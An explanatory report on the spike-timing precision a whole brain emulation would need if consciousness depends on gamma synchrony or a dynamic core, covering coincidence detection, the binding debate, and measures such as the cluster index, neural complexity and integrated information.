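# How Precisely a Brain Emulation Must Reproduce Spike Timing if Consciousness Depends on Neural Synchrony or a Dynamic Core

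## Spikes, rhythms and the levels at which a brain can be emulated

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing the workings of a particular brain in a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning the brain's structure in detail, then building a software model faithful enough to behave much as the original would have. It uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description, while a simulation need only match the outward results. Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain, and work on mice and humans is still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

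The level at which a brain is emulated determines how precisely the model reproduces the timing of nerve signals. This timing may matter for consciousness as well as behaviour. Several theories of consciousness hold that experience depends on both how much neurons fire and how they coordinate their firing. One example is the hypothesis that rhythms near 40 cycles per second bind the parts of a perception together. If one of these theories is right, an emulation with the correct average activity but the wrong timing might have a different experience from the original's, or none.

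### Spikes, rates and synchrony

Neurons signal to one another mainly with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long that travel down a cell's output fibre and release a chemical transmitter onto other cells. A neuron's spikes are much alike, so its output is roughly a list of the times at which it spikes.

A firing rate is the number of spikes that a neuron or a population produces per second, averaged over a stated window. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, distinguishes three ways to average: over time for one neuron, over many neurons within a brief window, or over many repetitions of the same stimulus. Each gives a summary of spikes. Brette concludes that the long argument between "rate" and "timing" accounts of the brain is lopsided. Those who think timing matters accept that rates vary with what an animal sees or does, but they deny that rates are enough to describe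 how the system works.

Synchrony means that different neurons spike together more often than their firing rates alone would produce, since two busy neurons will often fire within a few milliseconds of each other by chance. It often accompanies a rhythm, in which the activity of a population rises and falls regularly. Neurons that tend to spike at the same point in each cycle are phase-locked to that rhythm. In the gamma band, roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second, a cycle lasts between 10 and 33 ms. Inhibitory cells probably account for much of this locking. Ahmed and Cash (2013), in *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, review evidence that fast-spiking inhibitory neurons confine the firing of excitatory cells to a narrow part of each gamma cycle. A phase-locked neuron need not fire on every cycle, so one that fires 10 times a second can lock to a 40 Hz rhythm and skip three cycles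 in four.

### Why timing can matter when rates stay the same

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each firing at 10 Hz, and each arriving spike raises the neuron's voltage by 0.5 mV. The neuron sums the spikes that arrive within 5 ms and fires when its voltage reaches 10 mV above rest, so it needs 20 spikes in one window.

Together the inputs deliver 1,000 spikes a second. If those spikes arrive at random, a 5 ms window catches 5 of them on average, which add 2.5 mV. Chance clusters rarely make the neuron fire, since with independent arrivals only about one window in three million contains 20 or more spikes. If the inputs are instead locked to a 40 Hz rhythm, the same 1,000 spikes fall into 40 cycles, with 25 in each. If all 25 land in one window, they add 12.5 mV and the neuron fires. This may happen on every cycle, so the receiving neuron can go from near silence to as many as 40 spikes a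 second without any input changing its rate.

The effect depends on the average input staying below threshold. More generally, Brette (2012) states in *Computing with Neural Synchrony* that a neuron must fire on fluctuations above its mean voltage to be sensitive to coincidences. Recordings from inside living cortical neurons suggest that many do. The summing time in the example is also realistic, since it is around 5 ms in frontal cortex. If each input had fired at 40 Hz instead of 10 Hz, random arrivals alone would have produced an average of 10 mV, and synchrony would have added little.

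Measurements also support the figure of 0.5 mV, but the effect of individual spikes varies widely. Sedigh-Sarvestani, Palmer and Contreras (2019), in *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak*, recorded simultaneously from cells in the thalamus, the relay station beneath the cortex, and from their targets in the visual cortex of living cats. Across 36 connected pairs, a thalamic spike raised the target's voltage by 0.49 mV on average, but 37% of the spikes had no detectable effect, and in one pair a few produced more than 4 mV. With that much scatter, a volley of 25 spikes would raise the voltage by 12.5 mV, give or take about 3 mV, and would fall short of threshold on roughly one cycle in five.

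Leak makes a bigger difference. The example counts every spike within 5 ms at full value, but in a real membrane the effect of each spike begins to fade at once. Börgers, Li and Kopell (2014), in *Approximate, not Perfect Synchrony Maximizes the Downstream Effectiveness of Excitatory Neuronal Ensembles*, start from the fact that some of the injected charge escapes before the target fires. If each input decays exponentially with a time constant of 5 ms, then 25 spikes spread evenly over 5 ms peak at only 7.9 mV. They reach 10 mV if they arrive within about 2.3 ms. The 2.3 ms figure applies only to this example. A human cortical neuron has roughly 10,000 inputs, according to *ASSET*, a paper on finding synchronous events in spike recordings, and a larger volley could arrive over a longer time and still reach 10 mV.

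Precise timing can also matter at one stage and not at the next. *Intense Synaptic Activity Enhances Temporal Resolution in Spinal Motoneurons* (2008) reports motor neurons that sum their inputs over a time about ten times shorter than the average interval between their own spikes, which makes them coincidence detectors. But the muscle fibres they drive respond too slowly for the exact pattern of those spikes to affect a smooth contraction.

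### What electrodes, EEG and MEG pick up

A fine electrode close to a neuron can register its individual spikes with millisecond precision. It also picks up slower voltage changes, called the local field potential, which come mostly from currents at the synapses of many nearby cells. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex record an electrocorticogram, and electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG). Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field, which comes from electric currents inside and outside the neurons (Hagen, Næss and colleagues, 2017, *Computing Brain Signals*).

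Only coordinated activity shows up well in recordings made at a distance. Current that enters a cell at a synapse leaves it elsewhere, and the contributions of thousands of cells largely cancel unless their synapses are active together. In deep sleep, large numbers of neurons are active in slow unison and the EEG shows big waves. The waves are smaller in alert wakefulness, and physiologists came to call this EEG pattern "desynchronized". Ahmed and Cash consider the word misleading, because the small, fast rhythms of the waking brain also arise from cells firing together, in smaller groups.

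EEG equipment samples the voltage at least 250 times a second, which is fast enough to follow a 40 Hz rhythm. Its spatial resolution is very coarse. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at a centimetre or worse, so each signal pools the activity of millions of neurons. A rise in gamma activity at the scalp could therefore mean that neurons have synchronised more tightly, that more of them have joined the rhythm, or that the synaptic currents have grown. Evidence from EEG or MEG that synchrony accompanies consciousness is thus only indirect evidence about spike timing.

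An emulation can also produce signals such as the EEG if its model neurons have enough spatial detail. The software in *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity* (2018) computes the current through the membrane of each part of each model neuron, then adds the currents up with weights that depend on position. *BlueRecording* (2025) applies a similar approach to 4.2 million model neurons of rat cortex, with virtual electrodes in the skull, on the cortical surface and 1 mm below it. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argue that brain simulators should predict such signals as well as spikes, so that experimenters can compare the model with a real brain. A model neuron without spatial extent cannot produce these signals directly, because its currents enter and leave at the same point and cancel. Estimating the EEG from such neurons requires an extra model.

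### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of brain emulation, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. For spike timing, the choice is among four kinds of model, listed here in order of increasing detail.

| Kind of model | What one unit represents | What timing the model carries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | A whole population, through a few averaged variables | The rise and fall of the population's activity, rhythms included |
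| Rate units | A neuron or small group, through its firing rate | Changes in rate that are slow compared with the averaging window |
| Spiking point neurons | One neuron without spatial shape, with a voltage and a threshold | The time of every spike, and so synchrony and phase locking |
| Multi-compartment neurons | One neuron as a set of linked segments with their own electrical properties | Spike times, plus delays and local events within the branches of the cell |

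More detailed neuron models require more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of activity for the simplest spiking neuron model, and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for one that includes the ion channels behind the spike. Event-abstracted emulations keep spikes but leave out the electrical process that produces them, and pass each spike along as a discrete message.

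Coarser models can lose the effects of spike timing. A rate unit that averages over a full second would register 10 Hz for every input in the worked example, locked or not, so it would miss the difference entirely. A mean-field model that updates every few milliseconds would do better, because it could represent the volley as a burst of population activity. But if five groups of 100 neurons were each locked to a different fifth of the 25 ms cycle, their summed activity would be flat. A neuron wired to only one of the groups would still fire on every cycle, and the population average would not show why.

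Most of the experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom polled at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought that emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks and models that include the chemistry inside each compartment. Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, finer events affect coarser ones only in ways a simple rule can capture. The theories that tie consciousness to timing bear on where that cut-off lies, and in particular on whether it can lie above the individual spike.

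### Exact and statistical timing fidelity

An emulation with spikes has exact timing fidelity if its neurons spike at the same times as the original brain's would have. It has statistical timing fidelity if it reproduces the brain's patterns of relative timing, such as phase locking, without matching individual spike times.

Three changes to the 100 inputs show how much these standards differ. If all the inputs are delayed by 7 ms, every spike time is wrong, but the receiving neuron fires as before, 7 ms late. If each input instead fires on different cycles from its original ones, at the same average rate, nearly every spike is out of place, many by more than 25 ms, but about 25 still arrive together. If each spike stays in its own cycle but moves to a random point within it, the number of spikes is the same and none moves by as much as 25 ms, but the receiving neuron stops firing. Only the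 third change destroys statistical fidelity, although it moves the spikes less than the second does.

An emulation probably cannot match a brain's activity exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial errors grow until the model diverges from the original. They accept this divergence as long as the emulation stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. Brette points out that a cortical neuron also responds differently each time an experimenter presents the same stimulus, in large part because the surrounding network is in a different state, and that most theories in which spike timing matters concern timing between neurons, not timing relative to the stimulus.

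Statistical fidelity is still a demanding standard, because it includes which neurons fire together and when. An emulation could have the right total amount of synchrony but get every group of synchronous neurons wrong. In one of Brette's simulations, 25 model neurons with differing properties received an inhibitory pulse of 300, 400 or 500 ms. After each pulse, groups of neurons fired within 2 ms of one another, but the groups differed with the pulse's duration. Three neurons that fired synchronously after the 300 ms pulse did not do so after the 400 ms pulse.

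### Three roles synchrony could play

A neural correlate of consciousness is the minimal neural activity jointly sufficient for a particular conscious experience. "Minimal" means that if any part were missing, the rest would not suffice. The definition doesn't specify why the activity suffices, and synchrony could be connected with consciousness in at least three ways.

Synchrony could be part of what consciousness is, roughly as heat in a gas is molecular motion. In that case, an emulation without synchrony would have no experience, however well it behaved and whatever its designers substituted for synchrony. The designers would also have to decide what counts as synchrony in a machine, because two spikes can coincide in the emulation's simulated time while the computer processes them at different wall-clock times.

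Synchrony could instead cause consciousness by producing some further state that consciousness consists in, perhaps by pushing signals past threshold into a wider network. The emulation would then need that further state, but could reach it without synchrony. In the worked example, making the synapses four times as strong would bring the unsynchronised neuron up to its threshold. It would be much harder to replace every effect of synchrony at once, on thousands of cells that each receive input from different groups.

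Synchrony could also be only a sign of consciousness. In an argument about firing rates, Brette observes that blood oxygen in the visual cortex varies with the orientation of the bars an animal is looking at, yet nobody concludes that the brain computes with oxygen. If synchrony is like that, an emulation can leave it out as long as it keeps whatever process causes both synchrony and experience. But missing synchrony could still indicate a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if coherent oscillations arise from the low-level workings of neurons and their connections, a model that gets those details right will show the oscillations without further effort. A detailed spiking emulation that never shows a gamma rhythm is therefore probably wrong somewhere. If programmers add the rhythm by hand, its presence is not evidence that the emulation is accurate.

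Recordings that show synchrony whenever there is experience are consistent with all three roles. A better test would be to disrupt synchrony and see whether experience disappears. But as the coincidence example shows, scattering the spikes also changes the firing rates downstream, so either change could explain the result. It is even harder to tell whether synchrony is part of consciousness or a cause of it. An experimenter would have to remove the synchrony, reproduce all its effects by other means, and then find out whether the subject was still conscious. The subject's reports would not settle this, because they are among the effects being reproduced.

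### Whether an emulation could be conscious at all

This report assumes that a brain emulation could be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that a successful "mind emulation" requires multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. Many who accept that an emulation could be conscious are computational functionalists, who hold that the organisation of a system's information processing determines whether it is conscious.

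*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers by how much each would rule out. The claim that physical time matters to experience adds a condition that a suitable computer might meet. But some proponents of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, hold that the physical components of a conventional computer have too little of that structure, whatever program it runs. Other theorists hold that the brain's processing has to be analog. If either group is right, an emulation on a conventional digital machine will not be conscious, however precisely it reproduces spike timing. Campero and colleagues note, though, that the demand for analog processing leaves open what neuromorphic hardware, which is modeled on neurons, could do.

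## What the gamma-binding hypothesis requires

The gamma-binding hypothesis began as an answer to a puzzle about vision. Different areas of the cortex respond to different features of a scene. Neurons in area MT, for instance, respond mostly to motion, and neurons in area V4 to colour and shape. If a red ball rolls past a green box, the brain registers red, green, round, square and moving at about the same time but in different places, so it needs some way to keep track of which features go together. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

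A dedicated neuron for every object would not solve the binding problem. Crick and Koch (1990) argue in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* that there are far too many possible combinations of shape, colour, motion, depth and position. Evolution and long practice can wire in some of them, such as the letters of a familiar alphabet. But people also see unfamiliar things, so the brain must be able to bind a new combination quickly and then undo the binding.

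The brain sometimes registers features correctly but combines them wrongly. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes a classic experiment in which Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people a few coloured letters between two digits. The main task was to report the digits. When people also reported the letters, they sometimes named a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R.

In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that each neuron carries two signals. Its firing rate indicates how well the stimulus matches the feature it prefers, and the timing of its spikes indicates which other neurons it currently belongs with. When someone sees a ball and a box, the neurons that respond to the ball fire together, and those that respond to the box fire together at other moments. Since a neuron can join one group now and another a moment later, a limited number of neurons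 can represent an enormous number of objects. *Synchrony Unbound* (Shadlen and Movshon, 1999) reports that von der Malsburg thought the spikes would have to coincide within about 3 ms. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (2026) quotes an earlier suggestion by Milner that neighbouring cells could tie a figure together by synchronising one another.

### Synchrony in the cat's visual cortex

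In 1989, Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer reported the finding that made the idea popular. They placed electrodes in the primary visual cortex (V1) of anaesthetised cats and moved bars of light through the cats' field of view. Groups of neurons fired rhythmically in response, at 40 to 60 Hz.

In the important comparison, electrodes about 7 mm apart recorded neurons that responded to different parts of the scene. When one long bar swept over both parts, the two groups of neurons oscillated together at about 50 Hz. Two shorter bars moving in the same direction produced weaker synchrony, and bars moving in opposite directions produced the least. The neurons therefore synchronised most when responding to what a person would see as a single object. On average, there was no lag between synchronised groups.

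This is weak evidence for a theory of binding. Shadlen and Movshon point out that the 1989 paper reported the 7 mm comparison for only two cases. The long bar also stimulated the neurons between the electrodes, which could have passed synchrony from one site to the other. Some laboratories, including the one that made the discovery, found the oscillations in about half of their recordings, but most others found them in 2 to 5%.

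They also disagree about how precise the synchrony is. Singer (2021), in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, says the synchrony was discovered in awake kittens, which makes anaesthesia an unlikely explanation, and describes the spikes as synchronised with millisecond precision. Shadlen and Movshon put the window in the 1989 data at 10 to 20 ms, several times wider than von der Malsburg's 3 ms. An emulation would need strict spike timing to reproduce millisecond synchrony, but its timing could be fairly loose if the window is 10 to 20 ms.

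### From synchrony to awareness, and the retreat

Crick and Koch turned this idea about vision into one about awareness. In their account, a scene first evokes responses in the feature areas. A map of conspicuous locations, perhaps in the thalamus, then selects one location by a winner-take-all process. This spotlight of attention may move every 60 ms or so. Feedback from the map reaches the neurons in V1, V4 and MT that respond to the chosen location and makes them fire in "semi-synchrony" at 40 to 70 Hz. The oscillation activates working memory, which holds the object's features for a few seconds, and the person is aware of the object.

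The synchrony is partial because many active neurons are not synchronized, and the frequency can vary from one occasion to the next. The oscillation adds no information beyond joining together what the neurons already represent. The weakest part of the hypothesis is the step from oscillation to memory, for which Crick and Koch admitted there was no experimental support.

They also suggested, very tentatively, a second kind of awareness. This "fleeting awareness" is rich in detail but lasts only about half a second or less, and it contains only features that the brain has already wired together. Because it does not depend on binding new combinations of features, a brain without gamma synchrony might not be completely unconscious even on the 1990 theory.

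By 2003 Crick and Koch no longer thought that synchronised firing was sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness. They identified the contents of consciousness with a winning coalition, a group of neurons that support one another's activity and compete with rival groups. An object's features were bound if they were included in the same coalition. Synchrony probably helped a new coalition to win by making its members' spikes more effective, but a winning coalition might keep itself going without synchrony for a while.

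This withdraws the claim that synchrony is enough for consciousness but still gives it a causal role. In a crowded scene, synchrony could determine which coalition wins and therefore what the person sees. But it would not always be necessary. Under the 2003 account, a simple input, such as a single bar in an empty field, might produce no synchrony at all because there would be little competition. That fits awkwardly with the cat experiment, where a single bar produced the strongest synchrony.

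### Singer's later position

Singer still defends binding by synchrony, but he distinguishes synchrony from sustained oscillation. Steady gamma rhythms appear mainly with special stimuli such as moving gratings. In awake animals, neurons tend to synchronise in short bouts at irregular intervals, and any accompanying oscillation usually lasts only a few cycles. He thinks oscillations help coordinate spikes but probably carry no information, and that firing rates and the relative timing of spikes carry complementary information.

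His best evidence comes from experiments with two overlapping contours that moved in different directions. The neurons that responded split into two groups, synchronised at the scale of milliseconds within each group but not between them. All the neurons raised their firing rates by the same amount, so rates alone could not distinguish the groups. In other experiments, neurons in opposite hemispheres fired together with no lag, even though signals take time to cross between them. This synchrony depends on the fibres that connect the hemispheres, since it stops when surgeons cut them. Simulations confirm that two-way connections can cancel out the delay.

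Singer and his colleague Lucia Melloni make a stronger claim about consciousness than the 2003 account does. Closer To Truth's *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, a summary that Melloni checked in 2025, describes consciousness as brief synchrony across distributed brain regions, especially in the gamma band and the slower theta band. Synchrony is then part of what consciousness is, but synchrony within one small area would not be enough, because it also accompanies processing that never reaches awareness. Whether long-range gamma synchrony tracks awareness in people is a question for direct tests.

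### The case for firing rates

Shadlen and Movshon object that synchrony could at most signal the result of binding. The difficult part is working out which edges belong to which object, and some other process would have to do that.

Shadlen and Movshon also doubt that neurons could detect the signal. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs that each fire 10 times a second, independently of one another. After any given spike, three more will arrive within 5 ms only 1.4% of the time. A coincidence of four spikes would then happen by chance only about once a second, which is rare enough that it could serve as a signal. But a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each spike it fires, so in a window of 5 to 10 ms, nearly every input spike coincides with others by chance. Coincidences within a millisecond might still stand out, but they doubt that cortical neurons can detect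 them, and reports of synchrony that precise are rare.

This argument works well against small coincidences but is less convincing when a large share of a neuron's inputs synchronise, as in the earlier example of 100 inputs. Such a neuron only needs enough spikes to arrive at once, so it doesn't have to distinguish special spikes from accidental ones.

Experiments that looked for synchrony during grouping have been more damaging to the hypothesis. In 1998 Lamme and Spekreijse recorded from pairs of sites in the visual cortex of monkeys that were judging a figure made of line segments. Activity at the two sites was equally correlated whether both responded to the same region of the display or one responded to the figure and the other to the background. Shadlen and Movshon considered this perhaps the most direct test so far, although the correlations were so broad in time that they may not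 have reflected spike synchrony.

Roelfsema, who had published in favour of synchrony in the 1990s, later ran a similar test with two colleagues. Monkeys had to follow a curve with their attention from a fixation point to a red circle at its far end, and ignore a second curve. Neurons in V1 showed no gamma synchrony, only weak synchrony on a slower timescale of about 100 ms. This was no stronger between neurons responding to the same curve than between neurons responding to different curves. One monkey had no measurable synchrony but could still do the task.

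Firing rates did change. Neurons responding to the target curve fired more than those responding to the distractor, and the increase spread gradually from the start of the curve to its end. Roelfsema concludes that the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of the neurons that represent them. A first wave of activity registers the features. Connections within and between areas then spread the extra firing through one object at a time, which corresponds to directing attention to that object. Roelfsema also suggests that this spread may be the "broadcasting" that global workspace theories equate with conscious access, which would link binding to consciousness.

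Histed and Maunsell used light to make neurons in the V1 of mice fire, with either a strong 3 ms pulse or a weaker 100 ms pulse that produced the same number of extra spikes. The mice detected both equally well, and pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference. This is good evidence that the rest of the brain can add up spikes over 100 ms. But the mice only had to notice that something had happened, whereas binding requires the brain to tell which of several active neurons belong together.

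Kirchberger and colleagues silenced V1 in mice at different moments after an image appeared. When they silenced it just after the first wave of activity, the mice could still see a striped patch on a grey background but could not pick out a figure from a textured background. The later activity is necessary for this kind of grouping. It includes the enhanced firing that Roelfsema describes, but silencing neurons removes both their firing rates and their spike timing, so this result does not favour either theory.

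Distance is another difficulty for synchrony. In V1, gamma synchrony between neurons disappears within a few millimetres, but Roelfsema notes that the neurons responding to the head and legs of one animal can be centimetres apart. Spikes in different areas are also only weakly synchronised. *Gamma oscillations in primate primary visual cortex are severely attenuated* (2022) reports that even small breaks in a stimulus greatly reduce the gamma rhythm in monkeys. Natural objects have many such breaks.

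Defenders of synchrony have replies to some of these objections. Singer argues that V1 does only the early stages of grouping, so we shouldn't expect all the V1 neurons that respond to an object to synchronise. He also thinks that if two objects both raise the firing rates of intermingled neurons, a pure rate code can't show which neurons go with which object. Roelfsema accepts that raised firing rates can therefore label only one object at a time, and cites evidence that people trace curves one by one.

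*Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (Karimian, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) is a newer reply that treats the limits of gamma synchrony as useful. Coupled oscillators synchronise if their natural frequencies are similar enough, and stronger connections allow them to differ more. In V1, higher contrast produces a higher gamma frequency, and nearby neurons have stronger connections. Neurons that respond to close, similar parts of an image should therefore synchronise most readily, and those parts often belong together. Eight people had to find a rectangle whose elements varied less in contrast than the background. As the theory predicts, they did worse as the contrasts became more varied and the elements further apart. When synchrony in a computer model of V1 was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were twice as high, while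 the model's average firing rate predicted very little.

This shows that synchrony could explain the behaviour, but Karimian and colleagues did not record from anyone's brain. Their comparison with firing rates is also limited, because the model's firing rates were just the frequencies of its oscillators. The model also left out the feedback from higher areas that is central to Roelfsema's theory.

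The direct recordings suggest that early visual cortex groups edges by firing rate rather than by synchrony. This weakens the original reason for linking gamma synchrony to consciousness, which was that unified experience needs binding and binding needs synchrony. But synchrony over longer distances could still matter for awareness.

### The timing each version needs

A gamma cycle lasts 25 ms at 40 Hz and 14 ms at 70 Hz. An error of 5 ms in one neuron's timing relative to its group is a fifth of the slower cycle and about a third of the faster one. An error of 12.5 ms at 40 Hz, or 7 ms at 70 Hz, puts the neuron half a cycle out of step with its group. The 1990 theory therefore requires an emulation to keep the relative timing of neurons that represent the same object correct to within a few milliseconds, even when those neurons are in different brain areas.

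The tolerance is tighter if several objects have separate labels at once. With synchrony precise to 5 to 10 ms, a 25 ms cycle has room for two to five distinct groups. Shadlen and Movshon count this limit against the theory, but Crick and Koch thought a limit like it might explain why people can attend to only a few things at a time. If the emulation's timing is slightly too loose, its first errors might be like the brown T, with features attached to the wrong objects. People who make that mistake are still conscious, so poor gamma timing would not necessarily leave the emulation without experience.

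Under the 2003 coalition account, an emulation would need the same precision, but mainly while coalitions are competing. It could in principle strengthen coalitions by some means other than synchrony, provided that the same coalitions won even the close contests, since a different winner would mean a different experience. On this account, the earliest spike to arrive may sometimes have an advantage, in which case the order of nearly simultaneous spikes would also matter.

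On Singer's version of the hypothesis, the right neurons in the emulation would have to fire in brief, precise coincidence, with or without a 40 Hz rhythm, and the rhythm alone would not be enough. To check this, an engineer would need to compare spike times across pairs of neurons, because a peak in the emulated EEG would not show which neurons had synchronised. If large-scale synchrony is itself consciousness, nothing could substitute for it, and the coincidences must also extend across distant regions, so errors in the delays of long connections could matter as much as errors in individual neurons.

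If Roelfsema is right, the timing requirement is much looser. The emulation would have to raise the firing rates of the right neurons and spread the increase through each object at the right speed. The spread takes roughly 100 to 300 ms after each eye movement, so the emulation would have to reproduce changes in firing rate over tens of milliseconds. It could ignore gamma phase except where phase affects those rates.

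None of these versions requires exact timing fidelity. The oscillations in the cat experiments were not locked to the stimulus, so the same bar would have produced spikes at different times on each pass even in the original brain. The synchrony versions do require statistical timing fidelity, meaning that the emulation must reproduce which neurons fire together, to within a few milliseconds.

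## What the dynamic core hypothesis requires

The dynamic core hypothesis starts from two features of experience in general. Each experience is unified, so nobody can see the left half of a scene as an experience separate from the right half. Each is also one of an enormous number that the person could have had instead. In 1998, Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman argued in the journal *Science* that the neural process behind consciousness must have both features. A later review, *Consciousness and complexity*, describes their paper as the first clear landmark in linking consciousness to complexity.

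In this hypothesis, the dynamic core is a cluster of neuronal groups, mostly in the thalamus and cortex, whose membership changes from moment to moment. Its members interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain, and they become integrated within hundreds of milliseconds. The core must also be able to enter a very large number of different states. A group of neurons contributes directly to experience only while it belongs to the core, so the same neurons, firing in the same way, may contribute at one moment and not at the next.

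### Reentry

Reentry holds the core together. Edelman and Gally (2013) define it as the ongoing two-way exchange of signals along reciprocal fibres that link two or more brain areas. Local populations of excitatory neurons simultaneously stimulate each other, but an individual neuron can take part even if none of the cells it excites sends a fibre back to it.

Reentry differs from feedback in the engineer's sense. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and sends a signal along a fixed path to reduce the difference. Its designer decided in advance what the signal means. Reentry has no target or error signal. Its signals run both ways along many paths at once, and their significance depends on connections that experience has shaped. If visual and auditory areas exchange signals while a dog barks, each affects what the other does next without correcting it, and the two may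 settle into a joint pattern of activity.

Reentry also tends to produce rhythms. Edelman and Gally suggest this could happen, for example, if the fibres from each area end mainly on inhibitory cells in the other, so that a burst of firing in one area briefly silences the other. They also think that synchronous exchanges bind the features of a conscious scene, so their account overlaps with gamma binding. But they treat synchrony as something reentry produces and uses, whereas Singer and Melloni treat it as part of consciousness itself.

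To reproduce reentry, an emulation mainly needs the right wiring and delays. A mean-field model with two-way connections between its populations has reentry in this sense, even though it has no spikes.

### The cluster index

Finding the borders of a core requires a measure of how strongly the elements in a group interact with each other compared with elements outside it. *Functional Clustering* (Tononi, McIntosh and colleagues, 1998) defines such a measure using entropy, H, which is how uncertain a system's state is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent fair coins have 2 bits.

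Mutual information is the entropy that two parts of a system share:

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

It is zero if the parts are independent. Integration, I(S), extends the idea to all the elements of a subset S. It is the sum of the entropies of the single elements, minus the entropy of S as a whole. The cluster index is the ratio of the two:

CI(S) = I(S) / MI(S; rest of the system)

A value near 1 means that the elements of S interact with the rest of the system about as much as with each other, so S has no functional boundary. A high value indicates that S is a functional cluster.

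The raw ratio must be corrected for the size of the subset. If four units always share the same state, any two of them have an integration of 1 bit and share 1 bit with the other two, so their ratio is 1. Any three have an integration of 2 bits but still share only 1 bit with the remaining unit, so their ratio is 2, even though they are no more correlated with each other than with that unit. Tononi and colleagues therefore divide both quantities by their average values in a comparable system whose elements are all equally correlated. In a simulation with 11 elements, six of which formed a cluster, the corrected index identified those six with a value of 47.

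An exhaustive search with this method is practical for one or two dozen elements at most, because the number of ways to divide a system in two roughly doubles with each element added. For a hundred neurons, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. An engineer could calculate the index for large groups of emulated neurons, or for a sample of the possible subsets, but not for every subset of an emulated brain.

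The index is also based on statistical dependence, so it may not distinguish neurons that influence one another from neurons that follow a common input. If a programmer drove every unit of an emulation with one artificial rhythm, integration would rise without any reentry.

Positron emission tomography (PET) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) have not filled the gap because they are too slow to follow a cluster that forms and dissolves within hundreds of milliseconds. Tononi and colleagues tried the index on PET data. fMRI is faster than PET, but Lundervold (2010), in *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics*, puts its usual resolution at a second or longer.

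### Neural complexity

A cluster could be strongly integrated and have almost no variety, so the hypothesis also requires high neural complexity. To calculate this for a system X of n elements, take every subset of size k, find its mutual information with the remaining elements, and average over all the subsets of that size. Then add up the averages for every k from 1 to n/2:

C(X) = Σ ⟨MI(Xₖ; X − Xₖ)⟩, for k = 1, 2, …, n/2

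Here Xₖ is a subset of k elements, and the angle brackets stand for the average. The sum stops at n/2 because larger subsets would repeat the same divisions. Complexity is high if the parts can enter many different states and those states affect the rest of the system.

A system of four units, each on or off with equal probability, shows how this works. If the units are independent, no part shares information with any other, and the complexity is 0. If all four are always in the same state, every part shares 1 bit with the rest. The average is then 1 bit for single units and 1 bit for pairs, which add up to a complexity of 2 bits.

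If the four units instead follow the pattern a, b, a, b, where a and b are independent coin tosses, each unit has a copy among the other three and shares 1 bit with them. There are six ways to choose two units. Four of these separate both units from their copies, so each half fully determines the other and they share 2 bits. The other two keep the copies together, and the halves share nothing. The average is 8/6, or 1.33 bits, and adding the 1 bit for single units gives a complexity of 2.33 bits.

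| Four units | Average for single units | Average for pairs | Neural complexity | Least information shared across any division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b, a, b, with a and b independent | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 0 |
| a, b, a, b, with b matching a three times in four | 1 | 1.27 | 2.27 | 0.19 |

Global synchrony therefore does not maximise complexity. The difference is small with four units but grows quickly as units are added. With 100 units, complete synchrony gives 50 bits, while 50 independent pairs of twins give about 854. The hypothesis differs most here from any simple rule that more synchrony means more consciousness, so seizures and deep sleep are very useful tests.

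The example also shows a weakness in neural complexity as a measure of consciousness. The a, b, a, b system has the highest score in the table, but it consists of two independent pairs. Each pair is its own functional cluster, so there is no reason to expect a single experience from all four units. A core therefore needs to be a single functional cluster with variety inside it. The last row of the table is closer to what the hypothesis requires. If b matches a three times in four, where chance would give two in four, the pairs share a little information and the complexity hardly falls. The equivalent in a brain would be groups of neurons with tight coordination within each group and loose coordination between groups.

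After working with Edelman, Tononi built the requirement for unity into a single number. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) sets out integrated information theory, which calculates how strongly the parts of a system affect each other. For a system divided into parts A and B, one replaces A's outputs with random noise, so that B receives every possible input from A, and measures how much B's responses vary as a result. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. The system's integrated information, Φ, is this total for the division across which the parts affect each other least, allowing for their size, rather than an average over all divisions.

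Because the noise comes from A itself, Φ measures what A causes in B, so a rhythm imposed on both from outside would not raise it. In Tononi's simulations, eight elements linked into a single network by varied connections had a Φ of 74 bits. With the same amount of connection, Φ was only 20 bits if the connections were uniform or if they joined the elements into separate modules.

This kind of test would be easier to run on an emulation than on a brain. A programmer could replace the output of any group of units with noise, record the effects, restore the earlier state and try another group. There would still be too many possible divisions to test them all, so the result would be an estimate.

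### The window and the interactions inside it

"Hundreds of milliseconds" refers to how long the core takes to become integrated and how long it stays integrated, not to a tolerance for spike timing.

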